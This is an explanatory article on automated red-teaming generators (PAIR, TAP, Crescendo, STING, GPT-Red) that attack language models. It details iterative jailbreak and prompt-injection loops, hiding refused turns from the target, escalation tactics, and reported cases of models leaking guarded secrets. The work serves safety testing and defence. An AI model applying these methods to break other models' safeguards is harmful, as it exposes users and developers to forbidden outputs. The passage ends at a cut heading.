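# Automated attack generators that learn from earlier attempts: how they test AI models, what they find, and how they could be misused

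## What an attack generator does, and what independent tries can miss

An attack generator is an AI system that writes attacks on another AI model, so that the people responsible for that model can find its failures before someone exploits them. Testing a system by attacking it is called red teaming. At first, people red-teamed chatbots by hand, typing in prompts they thought might cause failures, but this is slow and expensive, and people can overlook things. In 2016, Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after hostile users got it to send racist messages to more than 50,000 followers, an attack Microsoft had not prepared for.

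Some generators write every attack from scratch, while others draw on the target's last reply, a store of old attacks, or training on thousands of earlier attempts. How much earlier attempts help depends on how well a generator works without them.

### Attacker, target, judge and goal

As a harmless example, suppose a company's staff chatbot has a four-digit PIN in its standing instructions, with an order never to disclose it. A tester wants to know whether the order holds. The chatbot is the target, the model or agent under test (researchers tend to call it the defender when they train it against the attacks). The goal is the specific forbidden behaviour that an attack tries to produce, here a reply that gives away the PIN. A second model, the attacker, receives the goal and writes messages to the target. A judge then decides whether the attack succeeded. For a PIN, a few lines of code that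 search the reply for the four digits are almost enough, although they would miss digits spelled out as words. For vaguer goals, the judge is a trained classifier, another language model or a person, and all of these make mistakes.

In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) ran a test similar to the PIN test on three commercial models. In one session, Claude Opus 4.6 refused a direct request for a password but later printed the password while explaining encoding.

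A turn is one message to the target and its reply. An attempt is one complete try at a goal, begun in a fresh conversation, and it may last one turn or many. The query budget caps how often the attacker may call the target for one goal. Testers usually report an attack success rate. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that this name is misleading, because the rate generally gives the share of goals that the attacker reached, not the share of attacks that worked. If one success is enough to count a goal as reached, an attacker that extracts the PIN on its fiftieth attempt scores the same as one that extracts it on its first.

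### Kinds of attack and kinds of access

A jailbreak is a user's attack that gets a model to give help its developer has forbidden. A prompt injection is text that gets a model to follow instructions from someone without the authority to give them. The injection is direct if the attacker types it to the chatbot, as when an employee sends a message that overrides the company's order about the PIN. It is indirect if the attacker plants it in material the chatbot will later process, such as a document it summarises for somebody else. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) mentions injections in local files, webpage banners, email bodies and the output of software tools. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of the US standards agency NIST, also puts direct prompting attacks and indirect prompt injection under separate headings.

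Jailbreaks and direct injections are similar, since both arrive in the user's own message. Indirect injections differ more in their goals. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024) observes that a jailbreak aims at severely unsafe output, whereas an indirect injection can aim at anything the user did not want, even a reply in the wrong language. A generator of indirect injections therefore can't rely on a single judge to cover every goal.

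Attackers also differ in what they can see. An attacker with black-box access sees only the target's inputs and outputs. White-box access adds internal signals. *SoK* (Li, Wulianghai and colleagues, 2026), a systematisation of multi-turn jailbreaks, gives attention scores and hidden states as examples. Some attacks need white-box access because they follow the target's gradients, which show how a small change to the input would change the output. An attacker that only writes messages and reads replies can work on any model that will answer it, including someone else's.

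### Single-shot generation

The simplest generator writes each attack without using earlier attacks or their results. This is single-shot generation, and the pattern for it comes from *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022). The target was a chatbot built on Gopher, a DeepMind language model with 280 billion parameters. The attacker was also Gopher, given a one-line prompt to continue a numbered list of questions to ask someone. A smaller version of Gopher, trained to recognise offensive replies in conversation, served as the judge.

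The attacker writes test questions, the target answers them, and the judge picks out the bad answers. The attacker used a fresh random seed for each question and produced half a million distinct ones. The judge found 18,444 of the answers (3.7%) offensive, though only about 2% of the questions were offensive themselves. The same questions also drew 1,709 replies that reproduced passages from the training data. Of the 100 noun phrases most likely to mark an offensive reply, 37 did not appear in a dataset of conversations that paid human adversaries had produced, so the method found some that those people had missed.

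Single-shot generation takes few resources, covers a wide range of cases and finds many failures, at least against a chatbot of that era. Perez and colleagues took a run that finds no failures as evidence that the target is at low risk on the kind of cases tested. The strength of that evidence depends on the number of tries.

### The arithmetic of repeated tries

Suppose each attempt at a goal succeeds with probability p, and no attempt affects another. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and N attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance of at least one success is therefore

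1 − (1 − p)^N.

If each independent attempt has a success probability p of 0.01, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has about a 63% chance of reaching the goal at least once, since 0.99^100 is about 0.37. If p is 0.0001, 100 attempts give a chance of only about 1%, and the attacker would need about 10,000 attempts to get back to 63%. Even if all 100 attempts fail, that result is still consistent, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a success probability of nearly 3%.

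Real goals differ in difficulty, so a better model gives each goal its own success probability p and treats the attempts as independent once p is fixed, as *The Great Pretender* (2026) does. If a tester makes 100 attempts at each of 100 goals, 50 with p = 0.01 and 50 with p = 0.0001, the attacks should succeed on about 32 of the easier goals and, with luck, one of the harder ones. The tester then reports an attack success rate of about 32% of goals, but no one can tell from that figure that half the goals have p = 0.0001. The results for individual goals don't help much either, because about 18 of the easier goals also have no successful attempts and can't be distinguished from the harder ones.

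Chouldechova and colleagues found this effect in real data. They sampled 49 replies to each of 100 harmful prompts from two Llama 2 chat models, and repeated this under 49 settings of the controls, such as temperature, that govern how randomly a model picks its words. The average chance that a single reply would succeed stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures. But the share of prompts with at least one success in 49 replies rose as the settings became more random. Many prompts became less likely to succeed on a single try, but more of them went from almost no chance to a small one, and a small chance on each try becomes a much larger chance of at least one success over 49 tries.

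Simply repeating a request can produce results that look like those of a sophisticated attack. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, gave Llama 2-7B 50 harmful requests in their original wording, and none succeeded in the main benchmark. They then sampled 100 replies to each request at an ordinary temperature. Half of the requests succeeded, according to the stricter of the two judges used. That figure may be too high, because some of the replies were incoherent and picking the best of 100 gives a judge 100 chances to be wrong. Even so, one refusal is weak evidence that a model will keep refusing the same request.

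Nguyen and colleagues caution that the formula may not describe adaptive attacks, in which later tries depend on earlier ones. A hundred small edits of one bad idea are also not equivalent to a hundred independent tries. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) adds that the curve of success against budget differs for near-duplicates, independent variations and adaptive attacks.

### Three kinds of failure that independent tries can miss

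Very rare failures are the clearest example of what independent tries can miss. Even a failure rate of one in ten thousand matters when deployed models answer billions of queries a day. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines the elicitation probability of a query as the chance that one sampled reply to it shows the unwanted behaviour. The researchers found many queries where this chance was above zero but below 1%. If n queries have elicitation probabilities p₁ to pₙ and each gets one reply, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). A few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities often account for most of that chance, and a small test will probably not include them.

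A partial remedy that needs no adaptation is to forecast the risk at large numbers of queries from a small test. Jones and colleagues convert each query's probability p of producing a particular output into a score, −log(−log p), and fit a straight line to the ten highest scores. They use a straight line because, in theory, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score should fall roughly linearly in the tail. By extending the line from 900 queries, they forecast the risk at 90,000, and 86% of their forecasts about misuse came within a factor of ten of the true value. That is a wide margin, and a line through ten points is sensitive to which queries happened to be in the test. The method also relies mostly on reading p from the model, and someone who sees only text would have to estimate it by repeated sampling.

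Other failures need a prior conversation. Suppose the chatbot reveals the PIN only if it agreed, several turns earlier, that the user works in security. Then p is zero for any opening message on its own, and 1 − (1 − 0)^N is zero however large N is. Perez and colleagues looked for such failures by letting attacker and target talk for up to eight turns each, in 4,000 dialogues per method. With every adversarial method, the share of offensive replies tended to rise as the conversation went on, and a run of offensive replies made the next one more likely to be offensive too. Testers miss such failures mainly by sending single messages, rather than by keeping their tries independent. They can run thousands of long conversations independently of one another, but within each conversation the attacker must read the replies and respond to them, which is already a use of experience.

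The remaining failures are specific to one target. In a test by Jain and colleagues that involved guarding a secret, Opus 4.6 failed in 30 of 60 series of attacks, GPT-5.4 in 6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 3. In a test with forged claims of authority, Gemini failed in 26 of 60, GPT-5.4 in one and Opus in none. The researchers also replayed the inputs from 62 successful series against all three models. A series worked again in 67.2% of trials on the model it had originally beaten, but in 11.8% on the other two. Transfer, the success of an attack on a target it was not developed against, was therefore mostly poor, although series that had beaten GPT-5.4 also beat Gemini in 26 of 36 trials. An attacker that cannot see the results of earlier tries has no reason to favour the approach that works on a particular target. It may still find that approach by chance, so the replays do not prove that independent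 tries would have missed these failures. They do make it likely that p was small, and the same researchers' comparison of attackers with and without a memory supports this too.

### Where an attacker keeps its experience

The attacker keeps a record that the target has no access to. In Li and colleagues' notation, the target's reply depends on the current query and the history of that conversation. The attacker's next query depends on these and also on the goal, the current strategy, and whatever it has carried over from other conversations.

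Jain and colleagues built their benchmark around an attacker that kept a private record of its past inputs, the target's replies and the judge's feedback. The attacker had up to 15 rounds, and in each one it read an outcome and wrote its next attack. The target began each round with no memory of earlier ones.

It matters that only the attacker remembers earlier rounds. When the researchers let the target remember them too, successes fell from 31 of 54 series to 17, and when they also rewrote the attacker's instructions to suit a continuing dialogue, successes fell to 8. The Gopher chatbot, by contrast, got worse as its conversations lengthened. The two experiments differ too much for a direct comparison, partly because the models are four years apart, but a shared conversation evidently can make a target more resistant to attack as well as less.

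An attacker can keep earlier experience in four places:

- The current conversation. The attacker reads the last reply and shapes its next message accordingly. The target sees all of this.
- Notes on the current goal. These outlast a single conversation and stay private, like the record in Jain and colleagues' benchmark, but they serve one goal only.
- A library used across goals, also called a strategy library: a stored, searchable collection of attack approaches and their results. Perez and colleagues had a crude forerunner of it. They kept a pool of earlier questions and put five at a time into the attacker's prompt as examples, favouring questions that had drawn offensive replies. The share of offensive replies rose, and the new questions stayed about as varied as before.
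- The attacker's trained weights. Perez and colleagues also trained their attacker by reinforcement learning, with a reward for each offensive reply and a penalty for straying from the original model. Under the lightest penalty it drew offensive replies more than 40% of the time, up from 3.7%, but 78% of its questions now contained the word "invisible". This is mode collapse, an attacker's narrowing to a few approaches that it reuses everywhere.

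Many systems combine these. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train an attacker to find prompt injections against a browser agent, so the attacker's past successes and failures shaped its weights. OpenAI's later attacker, GPT‑Red, also has trained weights, but it still works towards each goal by sending a prompt, observing the response and trying again.

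## How an attacker revises its attack after each reply

Attackers that learn from each reply all use much the same loop. They differ mostly in what they keep from a failed message and how much of it they leave in the target's conversation history.

### The loop, step by step

Suppose an attacker wants the PIN from the company chatbot. It first chooses an approach, such as posing as a new employee, and writes a message based on it. The chatbot replies, and the judge scores the reply, say 1 for a flat refusal and 10 for the PIN itself. A 10 ends the loop. After any lower score, the attacker can build on the reply with another message (advance), rewrite the message that failed (retry), go back to an earlier point in the conversation (restart), or give up (terminate). These names come from *MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026).

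Li and colleagues describe the loop as a general algorithm. The attacker's state consists of its current strategy σ, the history H of every conversation it is running, and, if there are several, a shared record S that links them. Turn t then goes as follows.

1. The attacker updates its strategy by drawing σₜ from a probability distribution μ(· | σₜ₋₁, Hₜ₋₁, Sₜ₋₁). The new strategy depends on the old one, the histories and the shared record, but chance plays a part too.
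2. The attacker follows the new strategy to write a message for each conversation.
3. The target replies, and the message and reply go into the history.
4. The attacker updates the shared record.
5. The judge compares an output, usually the latest reply, with the goal and gives it a score sₜ.

The attack succeeds at the first turn where sₜ reaches a threshold τ, and fails if this doesn't happen within the turn budget N. N limits turns, not calls to the target. An attacker with four conversations open makes four calls per turn, so it uses up its query budget four times as fast as an attacker with one.

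Any learning within a goal happens mostly in step 1, and attackers handle that step in very different ways. In some of the attacks that Li and colleagues reviewed, a person fixes the whole sequence of strategies in advance, regardless of the replies. In others, an optimisation algorithm uses the scores to pick the next strategy, or a language model reads the reply and works out in words why the last message failed.

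The formal model is too simple in one respect, because it gives attacker and target the same history of each conversation and never removes anything from it. Several real attackers deliberately keep parts of the history that the target no longer has. PAIR, TAP and Crescendo, three designs from 2023 and 2024 that later researchers still build on or compare against, all do this in some form.

### PAIR: rewriting one prompt

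*Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) introduced Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement (PAIR). The attacker is an ordinary language model with instructions and a goal. It writes a prompt and a short assessment of how to improve on the previous one. The target answers, and the judge decides whether the answer reaches the goal. If it does not, the prompt, the answer and the verdict go back to the attacker, which writes a new version.

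The target receives only the newest prompt, so each round is a new one-turn conversation. The attacker keeps the full history of its own chain of revisions. It usually runs many chains in parallel, but what it learns in one is not available in the others.

Chao and colleagues normally ran 30 chains of three rounds each, or at most 90 calls to the target per goal. With Mixtral, an open model, as the attacker, PAIR achieved 88 of 100 goals on the open model Vicuna, 48 on GPT-4, 4 on Llama 2 and none on Claude 2. When they allowed 12 rounds per chain, the attack was most likely to succeed in the first or second round, and later rounds added less and less. Beyond 50 rounds the results got worse because the attacker kept repeating itself.

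Part of PAIR's success comes from its 30 independent starts rather than from revision, because the attacker writes the first prompt of each chain before it has seen any reply.

### TAP: branching and pruning

*Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023), published two months after PAIR, extended it into Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP). PAIR writes one new version of a prompt, while TAP writes several and keeps the best. The size of the search depends on the branching factor b (how many new versions the attacker writes of each prompt), the width w (how many prompts TAP keeps after each round) and the depth d (the maximum number of rounds).

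In each round, the attacker writes b versions of every remaining prompt. Before querying the target, TAP uses an evaluator model to remove versions that no longer ask for the original goal. The target answers the rest, and the evaluator scores each answer from 1 to 10, where 10 counts as success. If no answer scores 10, TAP keeps the w prompts with the highest scores and starts the next round. PAIR is the special case with b = 1 and no pruning.

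Each branch keeps its own history of prompts, answers and scores. The attacker writes the b versions from the same history, without seeing how the others do. When TAP prunes a branch, it also discards that branch's history, so the attacker can't learn from the failed prompt and can repeat its mistake in another branch.

Mehrotra and colleagues tested the parts separately on GPT-4 Turbo, with 50 goals, b = 4, w = 10 and d = 10.

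| Version | Goals reached | Average calls to target |
|---|---|---|
| Full TAP | 84% | 22.5 |
| No off-topic check | 72% | 55.4 |
| No branching | 48% | 33.1 |

The version without branching was run 40 times for each goal, and any success counted, so its lower success rate was not due to too few attempts. The evidence that the off-topic check improves success is weaker, since the difference between 84% with it and 72% without it is six goals, but the check clearly saves calls.

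The averages are low partly because TAP stops as soon as it succeeds. These settings allow up to 4 + 16 + 8 × 40 = 340 calls per goal, and TAP uses far more of them against a resistant target. Against Claude 3 Opus, TAP averaged 116.2 calls and achieved 60% of goals, while PAIR averaged 55.0 calls and achieved 24%.

Later researchers have mostly treated TAP as a basic search method to build on. Li and colleagues use it as the standard example of an attack that explores several branches. *Persona-Conditioned Adversarial Prompting* (2026) restates it as beam search, a general technique that keeps only the best few partial solutions at each step.

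### Crescendo: building up over one conversation

PAIR and TAP look for a single prompt that works on its own. *Great, Now Write an Article About That* (Russinovich, Salem and Eldan, 2024) describes Crescendo, an attack developed at Microsoft that opens with a harmless question on a related topic and moves towards the goal by building on the target's replies. Crescendo therefore requires a target that keeps the conversation history.

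In the automated version, the attacker writes the next question and a summary of the last reply. A refusal judge checks whether the target refused or a filter was triggered. If so, the tool deletes the question from the history that the target sees but keeps it in the attacker's record, marked as refused. The tool can backtrack like this up to ten times per attempt. If the target answered, another judge scores the reply, and the tool adds the score and summary to the attacker's record.

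The target's history contains the full text of every exchange except those in which it refused. The attacker's history contains all its questions and scores, but only summaries of the older replies. Neither history carries over from one attempt to the next.

Russinovich and colleagues measured how much the earlier turns matter in one three-question conversation with Llama 2 70B. They estimated a 99.9% chance that the model would comply with the last question, based on how its reply was likely to begin. Without the first question, the estimate was 17.3%.

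That is a single example, but Li and colleagues found a similar pattern with another method of gradual escalation. Asking GPT-4o directly succeeded on 12% of requests, repeating the request with small changes succeeded on 18%, and escalating over a conversation of comparable length succeeded on 71%. Length alone does not explain the difference, but part of it may come from the refusals that build up when a request is repeated, which could make the target more likely to refuse again. In a second test, the researchers kept the number of turns fixed and changed the order of the preparatory questions. On Llama 3, the attack succeeded in 82% of cases when the questions rose in severity and 48% when their order was random.

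Russinovich and colleagues made ten attempts at each of 50 goals on GPT-4. Crescendo succeeded in 56.2% of attempts and reached 98% of goals at least once. In the same test, PAIR succeeded in 40.0% of attempts and reached 76% of goals. PAIR reached 48% of goals on GPT-4 in Chao and colleagues' own test and 60% in Mehrotra and colleagues' test. The tests used different versions of GPT-4, goals, attackers and judges, so figures from separate papers are a poor basis for ranking the designs.

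Crescendo is now part of PyRIT, Microsoft's red-teaming toolkit. Zhang and colleagues combined parts of Crescendo with parts of X-Teaming, a system that divides the attack among several models, and the hybrid did better than both originals on 19 of 21 targets.

### Three ways to spend 20 queries

Suppose a tester is allowed to call the PIN chatbot 20 times. The simplest plan is to make 20 independent attempts, which the tester can send all at once.

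The second plan is one chain of 20 revisions. It needs the same number of calls, but they must run one after another. By the last message, the attacker can read 19 earlier outcomes.

The third plan is a tree with branching factor 4 and width 2. The attacker writes 4 messages in the first round and keeps the best 2. In the second round, it writes 4 new versions of each, for a total of 8, and again keeps the best 2. It writes 8 more in the third round. If every message stays on topic, the plan uses 4 + 8 + 8 = 20 calls to the target.

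| Plan | Calls to target | Calls to judge | Rounds | Earlier outcomes in the last message's history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent tries | 20 | 20 | 1 | 0 |
| One chain | 20 | 20 | 20 | 19 |
| Tree (b = 4, w = 2) | 20 | 40 | 3 | 2 |

The tree needs twice as many judge calls because the judge checks each message for relevance before it goes out and then scores the reply. When the attacker writes the last messages, it sees only the two earlier outcomes on its own branch, although the scores of all 12 earlier replies helped decide which branches continued.

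If the relevance check removes a quarter of the messages, only 3 + 6 + 6 = 15 calls reach the target in three rounds. The attacker can use the 5 calls it saves for most of a fourth round, which brings the totals to 20 calls to the target and 48 to the judge (28 relevance checks and 20 scores). The relevance check is worthwhile when calls to the judge are cheap and calls to the target are expensive or limited.

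Chao and colleagues' results suggest that one chain is a poor use of 20 calls, at least for an attacker like theirs. A chain that starts with a bad idea can use all 20 refining it. Six chains of three rounds, with two calls left over, would be closer to the split they recommend.

### Where the loop breaks

A judge's mistakes do more damage when the attacker revises its attack after each reply than when it makes independent attempts, because the attacker bases its next step on the judge's verdict. A false positive ends the search with an attack that failed, and a false negative makes the attacker abandon one that worked.

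Chao and colleagues compared six judges with the majority verdict of three experts on 100 prompts and replies. GPT-4 agreed with the experts 88% of the time, with a false positive rate of 16% and a false negative rate of 7%. The researchers instead chose Llama Guard, an open safety classifier, because they wanted few false positives. Its false positive rate was 7%, but it missed 47% of the successful attacks. If it missed as many while PAIR was running, PAIR kept revising many prompts that had already worked.

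Russinovich and colleagues used GPT-4 to judge whether replies had completed the task. Its evaluations sometimes stated that a reply had done so but didn't label it a success because the content was unsafe. They added a second judge to check the first one's reasoning, which reduced these errors but introduced a few new ones.

Numerical scores can mislead an attacker even when the final verdict is right. *Reject, Remember, Retry* (Novikova, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker that accepts a turn only if its risk score, from 0 to 100, beats the best so far. On HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, conversations that left the 0–20 range were two to five times as likely to succeed later, but higher scores added little. Of the conversations that reached 80–100 without succeeding, only 8.7% went on to succeed, compared with 18.8% of those that peaked at 40–60. The acceptance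 rule partly explains this, since almost nothing can beat a score of 95 and the attacker wastes its remaining tries. Still, the score seems to show whether the target has begun to engage more than how close the attack is to working. TAP ranks its branches by a similar score and so may prune the wrong ones, though the paper did not test TAP.

Goal drift is a related failure. An attacker that follows whatever the target responds to can drift to an easier request. In the PIN example, it might move from asking for this PIN to asking how companies choose PINs in general. The chatbot answers, and a careless judge counts the answer as progress.

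TAP's relevance check is meant to catch this drift. Without it, Mehrotra and colleagues explain, off-topic prompts can fill all ten surviving places, leaving none that address the goal. Novikova and colleagues also saw drift in their failed runs. Their attacker works from a short summary instead of the transcript, and a separate model updates that summary after each turn. In the failed runs, the summary recorded the new topic as the promising direction, and the next messages followed it. The researchers suggest tying the summary to the original task, perhaps by explicitly measuring how far it has moved from that task, but they have not tried this.

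A refusal can also make later attempts less likely to succeed, because the target processes its own refusal again at every later turn. Jain and colleagues' attacker did much worse once the target had access to earlier rounds. Starting a new conversation removes the refusal but also loses any useful context, while backtracking removes only the failed exchange. Backtracking is possible with many commercial models because the user's software resends the whole conversation with each call and can leave parts out.

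Novikova and colleagues tested whether backtracking is enough by itself. Their attacker backtracked after any turn that failed to raise the score, whether or not the target had refused. Each run had at most 20 calls to the target, including those for deleted turns. A goal counted as reached if any of five runs succeeded.

| Failed turns deleted for the target? | What the attacker keeps about them | Goals reached |
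|---|---|---|
| No | Summary | 35.6% |
| Yes | Nothing | 36.1% |
| Yes | Judge's explanation | 48.3% |
| Yes | Summary | 51.1% |

Deleting failed turns helped only if the attacker still had information about what had gone wrong. Without it, the attacker probably tried much the same thing again. The gap between the last two rows means little, because the figures average two benchmarks and one has only 15 goals, so a single goal there moves the average by more than three points. The targets in this test, GPT-4o and a small Llama 3 model, were also old by 2026. As a defence, Novikova and colleagues propose that the provider keep its own record of refused exchanges, so that the user's software can't erase them.

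Finally, the attacker may refuse to write the attack, since most language models have had safety training. When Chao and colleagues used GPT-3.5 as PAIR's attacker, it reached 69 of 100 goals on Vicuna, fewer than Mixtral (88) or even the much smaller Vicuna (78). They suspected that GPT-3.5's safety training held it back, but it also had more trouble with the required output format, and the test does not separate the two causes. Russinovich and colleagues also warn that safety training can make a model resist the attacker's role, but their own attacker, GPT-4, still reached nearly every goal. In these early experiments, safety training at most made the attacker less effective. Testers can avoid the problem by choosing a model with less safety training, or by training one specially to attack, as OpenAI did with GPT-Red.

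## Whether adaptation finds more than the same number of independent tries

An attacker that learns over 15 rounds will usually beat one that gets a single try, but so will an attacker that makes 15 independent tries. A fair test gives both attackers the same number of calls to the same target, with the same model writing the attacks and the same judge scoring them. The only difference should be whether the attacker can see how its earlier tries went. Two experiments from 2026 come close to this. Most of the better-known results don't, because the adaptive attacker also gets more tries, a better plan or a more lenient judge.

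### Two tests with equal numbers of calls

OpenAI ran one of these experiments as part of its work on GPT-Red. The attacker was a model whose weights stayed fixed throughout and which had not been trained to refuse harmful requests. The target, a model from the GPT-5 series, had an instruction from a high-priority source, such as its developer. The attacker tried to make the target break that instruction by writing text in a low-priority place, such as the user's message. In one condition, the attacker wrote N attacks independently. In the other, it called the target N times in sequence and could read each result before editing the attack.

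Both attackers reached more goals as N grew. The sequential attacker reached more than the independent one with the same number of calls, and its lead was largest when N was large. Independent tries probably reach the easier goals early and then keep failing on the rest, while a sequential attacker can still change its approach.

This result may overstate what an outsider could gain from reading replies. OpenAI's tool could also return judges' comments and the log-likelihoods of the target's words, which measure the probability the target gave each word it produced. Two refusals with the same wording can have different log-likelihoods, so the attacker may detect progress that the text alone wouldn't show. The attacker could also write code in a terminal to assemble variants of an attack, which may account for part of its lead.

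The other experiment comes from Jain and colleagues' benchmark of 21 scenarios. In each scenario, the target model has a job, such as reviewing code or drafting replies to support tickets, and the attacker controls one piece of its input. A program then checks the output for the forbidden result. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each attacked all three models, with five series for each pairing in each scenario, 945 in total. The table gives the share of series that had succeeded by a given round.

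| Rounds counted | Opus 4.6 as target | GPT-5.4 as target | Gemini 2.5 Pro as target | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.0% | 0.3% |
| 3 | 3.8% | 2.2% | 5.1% | 3.7% |
| 5 | 4.1% | 3.8% | 7.3% | 5.1% |
| 10 | 7.3% | 6.7% | 13.0% | 9.0% |
| 15 | 7.9% | 9.5% | 16.8% | 11.4% |

The abstract that Jain and colleagues published for the machine-learning conference ICML has slightly higher figures for 15 rounds, from 8.3% to 19.0%.

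The rise from 0.3% to 11.4% doesn't alone show that adaptation had any effect, because it compares one try with 15. If every try had the first round's average success rate, 15 independent tries would succeed in at most 4.7% of series. But that average is based on only three successes. The true rate could be as high as 0.9%, and 15 independent tries could then succeed in 13% of series.

The timing of the successes is better evidence. If tries were independent and each series had a fixed chance of success per try, the success rate among the series still running could only stay level or fall from round to round, because the easier series finish first. In the benchmark, the rate rose after round 1. Three series succeeded in round 1 and 32 more in rounds 2 and 3, about 1.7% of the remaining series per round. The rate then fell to between 0.5% and 0.8%. With independent tries, at least a third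 of these 35 successes should on average have come in round 1, and the chance of three or fewer would be below one in a thousand. The attackers evidently did better once they had seen a reply or two, although they may also have used the first round to probe the target instead of making a serious try.

### Why the target should have no memory

This reasoning depends on the target starting afresh each time. A given message then has the same chance of success in round 15 as in round 1, so a lasting change in the success rate must come from the attacker and its private record. If the target also retained earlier rounds, the success rate might rise because the attacker had learned something or because the conversation had made the target more vulnerable. The conversation might also make the target more resistant, which could lower the success rate and hide whatever the attacker had learned.

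The effect of the target's memory also varies widely between tasks. When Jain and colleagues let the target remember, most of the drop in successes came from one scenario, in which the target extracts action items from a meeting transcript. Successes there fell from 13 of 18 series to 1. They fell from 13 to 11 in the scenario about guarding a secret, and stayed at 5 in a scenario with forged reviews of a conference paper. The attacker also needs to know whether the target remembers. When its instructions described a continuing dialogue but the target started afresh each time, the attacker succeeded in only 2 of 54 series.

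The researchers measured the value of the record directly by also running attackers without it. Across three scenarios, attackers with the record succeeded in 13 of 36 series, while those without it succeeded in none of 36, although they also had 15 tries per series, or up to 540 in all. Two of the 13 successes are doubtful because the target approved code that the attacker had already repaired, but 11 against 0 is still a clear difference.

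This is the most direct evidence that adaptation finds failures the same number of independent tries would miss, but the experiment was small. Eleven of the 13 successes came with Opus as the attacker and only two with GPT-5.4, so some models make much better use of a record than others. The comparison may also favor the adaptive attacker, because an attacker with no record works from the same information every time and may keep writing much the same attack. A stronger baseline would make the independent attacker vary its approach. The experiment also can't show which part of the record mattered, and a list of ideas already tried might have been enough.

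The same number of calls can also differ in cost, as Nguyen and colleagues point out. In a 15-round series, an attacker that rereads its whole record each round reads 14 earlier exchanges in the last round and 105 in total, while an independent attacker reads none. A tester who pays by the word could therefore run more independent tries for the same money. Calls to the target are still the right unit if the target is slow or expensive, or if its provider blocks users who send too many suspicious messages.

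### Results that mix adaptation with extra tries

Many published comparisons test a multi-turn conversation against a single prompt. *AutoAdv* (2025), for example, reports a success rate of 86% over five turns and 35% for single-turn attacks, and attributes the improvement to adaptation. But if each independent try had a 35% chance of success, five tries would succeed at least once 88% of the time (1 − 0.65^5). The actual rate would probably be lower because some goals are harder than others. Measuring how much of the improvement came from adaptation would require running the five independent tries.

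Earlier comparisons have other weaknesses. *Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models* (2024) found large differences between single-turn and multi-turn attacks, but the researchers ran each prompt only once and concede that chance could explain some of the differences. *M2S* (2025) cites success rates above 70% for people who attacked over several turns, compared with rates below 10% for automated single-turn attacks on strong defences. Those attacks differed in the type of attacker as well as the number of turns.

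Using several attackers raises the same problem. Jain and colleagues report that their three attackers together found 1.7 to 2.2 times as many unique successful inputs as the best attacker alone, but the three also ran three times as many series. Against GPT-5.4, Opus found 16 successful inputs in 105 series and the other two found 7 each, for a total of 30 in 315. At the same rate, Opus alone would have found about 48 in 315 series. The three models may well find different kinds of failure, but these counts can't show that, because inputs are treated as duplicates only if their wording is identical.

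### STING and the time to a first success

*Helpful to a Fault* (Talokar, Tarun and colleagues, 2026) describes STING, a system that tests whether an agent with tools will carry out a harmful task over several turns. A strategist model invents a harmless-looking persona and divides the task into phases. The attacker plays the persona and works through the phases in order. After each reply, one judge checks for a refusal and another checks whether the phase is complete. The attacker uses their comments to try again or move on. The attack succeeds when the target has completed every phase.

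The researchers used 44 harmful tasks in four wordings each, for 176 scenarios. STING could try up to ten strategies per scenario, with up to ten turns each. The scores below, out of 100, measure how much of the harmful task the target completed. X-Teaming is an attack that other researchers designed for chatbots.

| Target | Single prompt | X-Teaming, 5 strategies | STING, 5 strategies | STING, 10 strategies |
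|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next | 35.1 | 27.0 | 67.8 | 72.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 31.2 | 15.1 | 57.2 | 61.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 45.9 | 13.8 | 47.6 | 50.9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 24.3 | 5.0 | 29.7 | 34.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16.0 | 2.2 | 28.0 | 32.3 |

STING keeps the best score from up to ten strategies and 100 turns, so the comparison with a single prompt is far from equal. The single prompts also state the harmful task openly, while STING disguises it. The X-Teaming results are more informative. With five strategies, X-Teaming did worse than a single prompt on every target, which shows that extra turns and strategies don't help by themselves. Comparing STING with X-Teaming is not quite fair either, since STING's strategist was Gemini 3 Pro and X-Teaming used the weaker Qwen3-Next throughout. In a separate test with a smaller attacker model, replacing Gemini 3 Pro with a weaker strategist lowered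 STING's average score from 70.2 to 58.8.

The paper's way of measuring how soon an attack succeeds may prove more useful than these scores. Let Dis(s) be the share of scenarios in which one of the first s strategies succeeded. The measure, Restricted Mean Jailbreak Discovery (RMJD), adds these shares up to the maximum number of strategies:

RMJD = Dis(1) + Dis(2) + … + Dis(S_max).

Suppose an attack tries up to ten strategies per scenario and breaks each of two targets in half of the scenarios. If it always breaks the first target with the first strategy when it succeeds, that target's RMJD is 10 × 0.5 = 5. If it breaks the second target only with the tenth strategy, that target's RMJD is 0.5. Both targets have an attack success rate of 50%, but the second is much harder to break.

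RMJD could also help test adaptation, because independent tries give a baseline. If each try succeeds with probability p, Dis(s) is 1 − (1 − p)^s, and ten tries with p = 0.2 give an RMJD of about 6.4. An adaptive attacker with the same success rate on its first try should score higher if learning from earlier tries helps.

STING's results don't provide that test. Its strategist writes the strategies from the task alone, without seeing how earlier ones fared, so STING adapts within each strategy but not from one to the next. The measure also counts strategies rather than calls, and a strategy may take three turns or ten. Going from five strategies to ten added only 3.3 to 4.9 points to the scores, so most of what STING found came from the first five.

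### Defences that passed fixed tests

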